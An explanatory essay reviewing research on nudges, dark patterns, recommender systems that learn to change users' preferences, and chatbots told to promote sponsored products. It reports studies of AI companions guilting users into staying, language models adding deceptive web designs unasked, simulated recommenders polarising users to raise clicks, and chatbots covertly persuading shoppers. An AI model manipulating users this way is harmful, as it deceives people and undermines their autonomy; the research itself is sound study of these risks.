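The best-known estimate comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found that nudges moved behaviour by 0.43 SD on average, a small to medium effect. But this average depends on which studies get published. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.04 SD and many teams test it, each with 50 people in the nudged group and 50 in the control group. Chance alone will typically move their results by about 0.2 SD in either direction, so a team needs to observe an effect of about 0.39 SD for it to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant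 positive results, the published effect will be about ten times too large, or more, even if every team reports its work honestly.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that allow for this selection, and concluded that the evidence for an average effect disappeared. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) gives their corrected average as 0.04 SD and another team's as −0.01 SD.

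Some nudges may work even though the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues make this point in a quote in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022), noting that effects varied between studies in every domain except finance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different studies in the first place. On this view, neither 0.43 nor 0.04 describes anything in particular. Members of Maier's team agree in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation is an important issue.

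DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial, published or not, run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges for government bodies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, an 8 per cent increase on the rate without it. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, a 33 per cent increase. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

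The 1.4-percentage-point effect is probably the best guide to what a typical nudge achieves when an organisation uses it at scale. It is small for any one person, but across 23 million people it would change the behaviour of about 320,000. Results also vary by subject. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, again found no convincing effect on climate-related behaviour after correcting for publication bias.

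None of these averages isolates the effect of personalisation. In principle the gain could be large. Suppose a morning reminder raises gym attendance by 5 points among half of the members and lowers it by 5 points among the other half by annoying them. The average effect is zero, but a system that learned whom to remind could raise overall attendance by 2.5 points. Personalisation only works if people differ in a stable way that the software can detect. The meta-analyses found variation between studies, which may come from differences in the nudges and settings, so they do not establish that people differ enough for personalisation to help. A convincing test would compare personalised nudges with the single nudge that works best on average.

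### When refusing is made difficult

The nudge units were mostly trying to encourage something useful and left refusal easy, but a commercial designer can promote something useless and make it hard to refuse. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019), Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the effect of such designs. They told a representative sample of Americans that enrolment in an identity-theft protection plan was automatic, and randomly varied what people had to do to decline it.

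In the control group, which could simply accept or decline, 11.3 per cent kept the plan. A mild version labelled acceptance as the recommended choice, and people who wanted to refuse had to go to a further screen and say that they did not want to protect their data. In that group, 25.8 per cent kept the plan. An aggressive version added more screens and made people wait before each "no", and 41.9 per cent kept the plan.

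These effects are far larger than 1.4 points. The comparison is rough, because the participants answered a one-off survey and never had to pay for the plan, whereas the nudge units tried to change real-life behaviour. But it suggests that obstruction works much better than encouragement. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective, while messages urging people to act immediately did not raise acceptance. In the cookie experiment, too, hiding an option had more effect than changing its appearance.

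The aggressive version of the dark patterns provoked a backlash, but the mild version did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. A company that watches both sales and complaints might therefore settle on mild dark patterns, which customers are least likely to report.

### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can steer people through conversation alone. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses the term "LLM dark patterns" for manipulative or deceptive strategies in the conversation itself rather than in the layout of a page. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind current chatbots.) A chatbot can fit its wording to what someone has just said, unlike a countdown timer on a shopping site, which is the same for every visitor. Its memory of earlier conversations may also strengthen a user's sense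 that it understands them and so encourage further use, according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them.

The most detailed experiments concern companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined logs from three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations, and more often in longer ones. The software can detect from a farewell that the user is about to leave, while it can still reply.

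The researchers then audited six popular apps. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to the farewell used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as guilt, clinginess or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced no such replies, so the rate across all six was 31.2 per cent.

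To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The participants then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with one of six messages. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply had slightly different wording there.)

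| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" (fear of missing out) | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
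| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages sent by the "one more thing" group. It looks large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The difference in time between the two groups was 82 seconds.

Curiosity partly explained why people stayed after "one more thing", and anger partly explained why they sent more messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in 75.4 per cent of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one offered to reconnect after eight in the evening. An app that measured engagement by counting messages would record these attempts to leave as a success.

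The experiment was artificial in that participants said goodbye because a timer prompted them. Some may have been happy to go on talking, and someone who needs to catch a train might ignore the hook. Further tests found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but neither is much like a relationship that has lasted months. There is also some evidence that AI companions are not inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

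The last column of the table resembles the finding about mild dark patterns. Grabbing the user's arm and claiming to exist only for them made people want to abandon the app. "One more thing" held people longest and did not have this effect, so it was also among the safest tactics for the company, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

It is unclear whether anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues mention several possible origins, including developers' instructions and model training, and they do not know whether the designers are aware of how common the replies are. Some replies may follow the conventions of role-play, since Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, and seizing someone's arm at the door could be part of a character's story. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, but Flourish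 also has a different purpose and business model from the other apps, so the result does not establish where the replies come from.

#### Testing chatbots in general

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose language models for dark patterns. Each model received 660 prompts in six categories, some written by hand and the rest generated by language models. One category was "user retention", which includes attempts to build a sense of friendship that misrepresents what the chatbot is. Another was "brand bias", where a chatbot favours its own developer's products. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged all the answers, including their own, which carries a risk of bias. On brand bias, for example, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the other two judges were.

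The judges found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of the conversations. Rates for individual models ranged from 30 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61 per cent (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). User retention appeared in 77 per cent of the relevant conversations and brand bias in 29 per cent.

The overall figure of 48 per cent does not show that dark patterns are common in everyday use, though *AI Watchdog* cites it as a sign that they are. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so the everyday rate could be much lower. The test's categories are also broad, and one covers harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes, which has little to do with steering the user. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the test examined only what they wrote, not whether it changed what anyone did. The comparisons between models are more informative. Models from the same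 developer tended to have similar scores, which suggests that training and company policy affect how often these patterns appear.

### Dark patterns in model-written web pages

Language models also write the code for interfaces that other people use. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models to build 15 common components of an online shop and checked the results for deceptive designs. They found at least one in 55.8 per cent of the components and two or more in 30.6 per cent. The most common technique was interference with the layout, such as using colour to push shoppers towards one button or hiding essential information.

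Prompts that stressed business interests, such as increasing sales, produced significantly more deceptive designs. The 55.8 per cent is an overall rate, so the rate for someone who asks only for a checkout page may well be lower. But an explicit request for deception does not seem necessary. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how easily AI agents fall for dark patterns, cites an experiment by Veronika Krauß and colleagues in which ChatGPT added deceptive designs to websites unasked and without warning.

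The most likely explanation is imitation. Kran and colleagues mention earlier surveys that found thousands of dark patterns across 11,000 shopping websites, and at least one in 95 per cent of 240 popular mobile apps. A model that learns checkout design from existing pages will learn that checkouts often have a pre-ticked box or a faint "no thanks" link. The designers of those pages presumably knew what the box was for, and it will influence customers in the same way even if the owner of the new shop has never thought about it.

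## How can a system come to steer people when nobody designed it to?

A model that copies pre-ticked boxes from old web pages repeats a person's design. Steering can also arise without an example to copy, because training rewards it. A recommender's training setup contains an *incentive to influence* if the recommender could raise its reward by changing its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that raises engagement by drawing people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put so many hours into it.

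### A feed with two items

An invented example shows how such an incentive works. At each of ten steps, a feed shows a user one of two items, one calm and one outrageous, and scores 1 if she clicks it. The probability that she clicks the calm item stays at 0.3. The probability that she clicks the outrageous item starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time she is shown it, up to 0.8.

A system that maximises the next click compares 0.3 with 0.2 and shows the calm item. Her taste for outrage stays at 0.2, so the system makes the same choice every time and expects 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks. A system that maximises clicks over all ten steps shows the outrage item throughout and expects

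0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 5.9

Both systems count clicks and both have accurate information about her. They differ only in how far ahead they count.

| Step | Chance that she clicks the outrage item | Expected clicks so far, always outrage | Expected clicks so far, always calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
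| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The outrage policy can win even if no learner plans ahead. Suppose an engineer writes two fixed rules, "always calm" and "always outrage", and compares them in an A/B test, which assigns each user to one rule at random. The calm rule wins if the test lasts two steps, but over ten steps the outrage rule gets nearly twice as many clicks, so the company keeps it. Whoever chose the test's length was probably thinking about statistical precision, but the choice also decided whether the company would adopt a feed that changes its users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training, retraining and tuning could also select for systems that change their users, even if those systems only predict short-term behaviour, because companies keep the versions that make the most money.

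### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to look for such incentives before anyone trains the system, by drawing the situation as a *causal influence diagram*. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions, some for what its training rewards (utility), and the rest for other relevant facts, such as the user's opinions. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B or, if B is a decision, that the system knows A when it decides.

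The posts that a click-maximising recommender chooses can affect a user's later opinions, which can affect what she clicks. In a diagram of these influences, a path runs from the decision (which posts to show) through her opinions to the utility (clicks). Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X exactly when such a path runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Instrumental" means that controlling X is a means to gaining utility. A chatbot trained on users' ratings has the same kind of path, since its answers can affect the person who gives the rating.

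The formal definition compares two expected rewards. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision *d*, given what the system knows when it decides. U is the reward under the optimal policy. U(X_d) is the reward if X alone took the value that it would have had under *d*, while everything else stayed the same.

In the invented feed, the choice of a ten-step policy can count as one decision. The best policy shows the user ten outrage items and earns 5.9 expected clicks. If she saw the same ten items but her taste for outrage stayed where it would have been had she seen only calm ones, the expected reward would fall to 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. The other 3.9 clicks depend on changing her taste, so the system has an incentive to change it. The next-click system has no such incentive, because its reward ends with the current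 click and her later tastes cannot affect it.

The definition excludes side effects that do not change the reward, such as heavy TikTok users waking up later. It also excludes things that would be useful to control but that the system cannot influence, such as the opinions a user held before opening the app.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If each outrage item raised her taste for outrage by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the diagram would look the same, but ten outrage items would get only 2.45 clicks and the best policy would be to show calm items. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams don't show which incentives are stronger, and that whoever draws one has to know what causes what.

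Even a strong incentive may have no effect on what the system does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little data, too little training and a learner that settles on a mediocre strategy. For example, a feed that has shown outrage to each user only once has no data showing that repeating it works.

### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

Training a system to optimise only for immediate results should keep it from acting on an incentive to change people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how reliable this protection is. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A news recommender can cause it by changing what readers are interested in or who the readers are. If inflammatory headlines drive moderate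 readers away and the remaining ones are easier to predict, the recommender becomes more accurate without learning anything new about anyone. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt the behaviour, and *hidden* if it still would not. Designers may depend on an incentive staying hidden without knowing it exists, so the researchers built two very simple "unit tests" to check which training methods reveal such an incentive.

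In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction is zero for each. The test also contains a deliberate loophole. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers adds at least 0.25 to the current penalty, but it removes all the randomness from the other number at the next step, making that number trivial to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it uses the loophole.

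The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. Cooperating therefore means giving up some reward now to get more later, much like showing the outrage item while she still prefers the calm one. The researchers set the agent to count only its current reward, so it should defect, and it fails if it mostly cooperates.

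Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. The learners often failed when the population was large, even though each still learned from short-term results and nobody had changed the measure of performance. The selection step appears to have worked like the ten-step A/B test, by keeping learners that happened to give up short-term results for better ones later.

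Some failures had a different cause. Learners sometimes cooperated even when selection followed every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, had a similar problem without any selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, so that setting does not guarantee that a learner won't cooperate.

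The researchers also simulated a news site. Putting a topic at the top of the page made readers more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top story visited less often. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. Population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but it made the readers' interests change faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the audience was typically all one type of reader.

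Krueger and colleagues built these effects on readers into the simulation, so they could only test whether population-based training made the shift larger. The training did so for learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, but it made the shift smaller for less accurate ones. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely prevented failures in the unit tests but did not work well on the news site.

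### User tampering

Krueger's simulated recommender was a simple click predictor, and the incentive took effect through how the researchers selected among learners. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied recommenders designed to look ahead. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions, as the ten-step system in the example does. They report that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use RL.

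A recommender records clicks but not the reasons for them. Two students may click on the same articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Only the first is likely to want articles about national politics next, so an accurate diagram needs an extra node for the user's hidden interests. Recommendations can change these interests, which affect later clicks, so the diagram has a path from recommendations to the reward that runs through the user's interests.

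Kasirzadeh and Evans use this to define user tampering in two ways:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

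In the invented feed's comparison world, the chance that she clicks on outrage stays at 0.2 however often she sees it. A ten-step system trained there would show the calm item. In the original example, the ten-step system shows outrage from the first step, so it exploits user tampering. The next-click system starts with the calm item in both worlds.

Taken literally, though, the definition of exploiting also covers systems that merely adapt. Suppose an earlier version of the feed has shown the user the outrage item twice, so she would now click it with probability 0.4. A next-click system that has learned from such users will show it to her. In the comparison world, the same system would have learned that two showings make no difference, and would show the calm item. Because the recommendations differ, the definition covers this system, even though it never gains by changing anyone. A stricter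 test would count only systems that give up clicks now in order to change the user.

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans meets this stricter test. At each of 30 steps, a recommender chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Five simulated users had different chances of clicking on each, such as 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for a "strong left" user. The researchers included one way for recommendations to change users, loosely based on evidence that exposure to opposing views can make social media users more polarised. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user saw the other side's content, they became more likely to click on their own side's, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

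A recommender trained with Q-learning learned the same strategy for both left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist content, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing content, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it returned to left-wing content, which they were now more likely to click. For the strong left user, each right-wing item initially reduced expected clicks by 0.3, but together these items could raise the chance of every later click by up to 0.35.

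The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. Nothing could polarise the centrist user in this simulation, and the recommender showed that user centrist content. It also used the strategy on new users whose starting preferences were not in the training data.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarising strategy with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten steps, then mostly repeated whichever source had earned the most clicks. The two strategies earned similar rewards. The researchers find this worrying because training consistently led to the polarising strategy even though a nearly equivalent one existed. But the similar rewards also suggest that the polarising strategy gained little, and a learner might struggle to detect such a small gain among millions of noisy real users. The study used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best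 policy eventually, but the more complex "deep" versions used in industry have no such guarantee.

### How would the user have changed anyway?

People's tastes change for all sorts of reasons, so a platform that wants to know whether its recommender is changing people needs something to compare with. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method that relies on data platforms already have and can assess a recommender before launch:

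1. Train a model on past sessions to estimate each user's current preferences and predict which item they will choose from a list.
2. Let the model stand in for the users. The new recommender offers it a list, the model chooses an item, and this choice becomes part of the history on which the next list depends. Repeating this gives a forecast of how preferences would change.
3. Compare the forecast with changes that seem safe.

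Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for safe changes in preferences. The first is no change. The second is "natural" change, which ideally means how preferences would develop if a person could see everything available and had full control over their own development. Since nobody can observe such a person, the researchers instead use the preferences that people would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

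The test of the method used simulated users who partly adapt their preferences to what they expect to see. Users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The table gives the total value of the recommended items, measured by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to value the items | Next-step recommender | RL recommender |
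|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

A company that only measured engagement would choose the RL recommender. But its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the users' original preferences, and negative value when judged by their natural preferences. The next-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

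These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform could know. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained model's estimates instead, the two negative scores for the RL recommender became 1.28 and 2.05. The method still ranked this recommender below a version trained with a penalty for such shifts, but an auditor who had only the estimates would have underestimated the problem. The researchers also assumed they knew how preferences translate into choices, and deliberately set up the simulation so that an RL system would act on its incentive.

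#### The choice of baseline

Whether outrage or calm items come out as better for the user can depend entirely on which tastes serve as the baseline. In the invented feed, ten outrage items are worth 2.0 clicks by the tastes she started with, less than the 3.0 for ten calm ones. By the tastes she ends up with, the outrage items are worth 8.0. A random feed that shows each item half of the time also teaches her to like outrage, so it isn't a neutral baseline. By the tastes she would have developed with that feed, the outrage items are worth about 4.2, again more than the calm ones.

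Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise a similar objection. They ask whether "no recommender" should mean random items, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and what to conclude if people would naturally have become more polarised. Measuring change from a person's starting point avoids these questions, but then learning something from the news counts as a deviation.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) generalises the problem by replacing the single reward function, R, of the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker with a family of functions, R_θ. Here θ stands for what the person currently wants, and the system's actions can change it. The paper compares eight plausible accounts of what an aligned system should maximise, and each either may allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. For instance,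 a music app that served only its listeners' original tastes would have no reason to introduce them to jazz. Some judgement about which changes are good for people therefore seems unavoidable, and better data on the changes will not supply it.

### Drift without an incentive

A system can also change people when its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose the next-click system in the example occasionally shows a random item to keep its estimates up to date. After the outrage item has come up twice, the user would click it with probability 0.4, which is more than 0.3. Once the system detects this, it switches to outrage and stays there. She ends up with almost the same feed as under the ten-step system, although the next-click system optimises only for her next click. In this process, called feedback drift, recommendations change the user, the system adapts to the changed user, and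 its next recommendations change the user further.

Drift does not even require a system that learns. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, analyse a platform that keeps making the same recommendation. Opinions in their model range from −1 to 1. For a user without any social contacts, the opinion after each click is

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended content

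The weights α and β determine how much the user's next opinion depends on their original and current opinions. With the invented values α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, a user who starts at 0 and clicks on every item with a position of 1 moves to 0.3, then to 0.39, and eventually settles at about 0.43. If they stop clicking, they drift back towards 0.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that such users can protect themselves by clicking less whenever they notice that their opinions have moved too far, though they then miss content they might have enjoyed. This only works if people notice the change, and most participants in the X experiment on hostile posts said they had noticed no effect.

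From the outside, drift and a learned incentive can look the same. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly notes that it is hard to tell whether a system is learning people's preferences or nudging them. One sign of a learned incentive is that the system gives up engagement now to get more later. The ten-step system shows outrage when calm would be more likely to get a click, and the simulated political recommender spent a quarter of the session on content that its users rarely clicked. A drifting system would not be expected to do this, except in occasional random tests. The sign is not conclusive, because an A/B test can also select a fixed rule that does the same without learning.

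The distinction also affects what a company should change. Shortening the period over which the system counts its reward would weaken a learned incentive but do little about drift. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive to change people does not prevent the system from changing them by accident.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The evidence for learned incentives described so far comes from theory and from simulations in which researchers decided how recommendations would change people. The simulations show that common training methods can learn to exploit users' susceptibility to influence if it exists, but not how susceptible real users are or whether any commercial system has learned to exploit them.

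There is evidence of drift from a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign raised users' engagement, and the increase lasted after the campaign ended. The campaign changed what people did, and the recommender learned from this behaviour and changed how much space it gave different categories of content in their feeds. Several patterns, including these changes in the feeds and differences between users, suggest that the lasting increase came from the recommender's adaptation and not simply from persuasion or novelty. As with the two random showings of the outrage item, a brief push changed the data and the system then kept the change going. The experiment does not show that the recommender had learned to change people for the sake of later rewards.

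The angry content that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ranked feed does not show this either, since a system that only predicts the next response could also produce it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider the spread of anger and clickbait consistent with this kind of short-term incentive, but they also expect network effects and the supply of such content to contribute.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect anything more elaborate. Most platforms keep their recommenders secret. When Twitter published parts of its code, it left out the trained models' weights, which outsiders would need to test how the system responds to different users. A company could run the tests itself, but a positive result would damage its reputation.

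The question has become more pressing as platforms have adopted longer-term measures of success. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, one of the original reasons for moving to RL was to reduce clickbait, which gets a click now but may put people off later. A longer horizon can help because putting people off then lowers the system's reward. But it also rewards the system for making people easier to engage next month, even if that means fewer clicks today.

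## How well do chatbots steer people when they are told to?

A search page keeps its advertisements in fixed places. A shopper can scroll past the top row, look for the word "Sponsored" or install an ad blocker, although many people still fail to recognise paid results. With a chatbot, the same model answers the question, picks the options and describes them. If a travel company tells its chatbot to favour one hotel, the chatbot may describe it more warmly, add a sentence about the breakfast or raise a doubt about the hotel next door. The shopper can't scroll past these because nothing visibly separates them from the rest of the answer.

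Companies usually give a chatbot such instructions in its system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. In the experiments described here, researchers wrote the instructions, so the results show what models do with them and how people respond, but not whether any company uses similar ones.

### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this kind of promotion on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the experiment. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books it showed and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20 per cent of the time.

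There were five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement:** an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot that showed books in a row, sponsored ones first, with their original descriptions.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the same layout, but with instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the same instructions, plus a warning to participants that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of these.
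- **Hidden persuasion:** instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

In the four chat versions, each participant talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

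| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The paper's headline comparison is between the 61.2 per cent of readers who chose a sponsored book when a chatbot was told to persuade them and the 22.4 per cent who did so with paid placement on the search page. The first figure is almost three times the second, but placement on the search page had hardly any effect, since 22.4 per cent is not significantly above chance. Chat with placement is a more useful baseline because it had the same layout as chat with persuasion. Compared with that version, the instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly. By the measure of Hardt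 and colleagues, a shop that can switch this instruction on has a performative power of at least 0.34 over whether these readers choose a sponsored book.

The label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper's standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 12 points lower to 1 point higher, so labels may have helped somewhat. Even a 12-point drop would leave most of the effect of persuasion in place. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others, because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with different participants.

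It seems odd that the detection score reached only 35.1 per cent when the promoted books carried labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to how the chatbot argued. The question may also have lowered the score, since people told to expect promotion might not have called it bias.

Hidden persuasion was less effective than open persuasion, adding about 14 points to the chat-with-placement rate, compared with 34. In the hidden version, 14.6 per cent of people reported any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent in the open one. The main difficulty was noticing the bias, since those who did could usually say which books the chatbot was promoting.

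### Underselling the alternatives

To see how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three other language models check each book description for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only if all three agreed. In the open version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of the others. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Caveats were 55 points more common for the other books, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

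Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a mystery set in Scotland. It spends a paragraph on why the sponsored book suits someone who loved her last three choices, but calls a rival "a solid police procedural, though some find it slow". Each description may be defensible on its own, but the contrast steers her towards the sponsored book, and she can't easily judge whether it is fair if she has read neither.

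Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. They were also more likely to choose it when the chatbot tailored its recommendation to them. These are correlations, because each model chose its tactics as the conversation developed. For example, a reader who seemed undecided might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade. In the hidden version, the models treated the books more evenly, which accounts for much of the drop in effectiveness.

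The chatbots rarely stated outright falsehoods, and did so only 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Plausible claims with no support in the catalogue, such as claims about a book's critical reception, were much more common. An auditor who looked only for false statements would therefore miss most of what the chatbots were doing.

The experiment shows that telling a chatbot to persuade has a large effect, but not how much of that effect requires a conversation. An ordinary search page with equally slanted descriptions might have produced some of it, but none of the five versions included one.

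### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

The e-book readers were shopping, but *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied advertisements that appear when a person wants help with something else. The system classified each request into one of 576 topics and inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat history. It then picked a product at random from ten that matched the topic, and the model worked it into the answer. Someone who asked for travel ideas might get a detailed itinerary for Japan because the sponsor was a Japanese tourism business.

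The researchers gave 179 people a chatbot that showed no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, but 49 per cent of that group did not notice any advertisements. Some noticed that a product was mentioned but did not think of it as an advertisement. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about its advertising instead.

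This differs from the e-book result, where labels hardly changed what people chose, but the two studies measured different things. Tang and colleagues recorded opinions of the chatbot and did not test whether anyone bought the products. A person can trust a shopping assistant less and still choose the book it recommends. In both studies, many people failed to recognise promotion even when it was labelled.

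Salvi and colleagues note that earlier shopping experiments with chatbots relied on simple choices between two options or constrained laboratory settings. The e-book study is closer to real shopping because people could search a large catalogue, ask for what they wanted and expect to receive the book.

### When the sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

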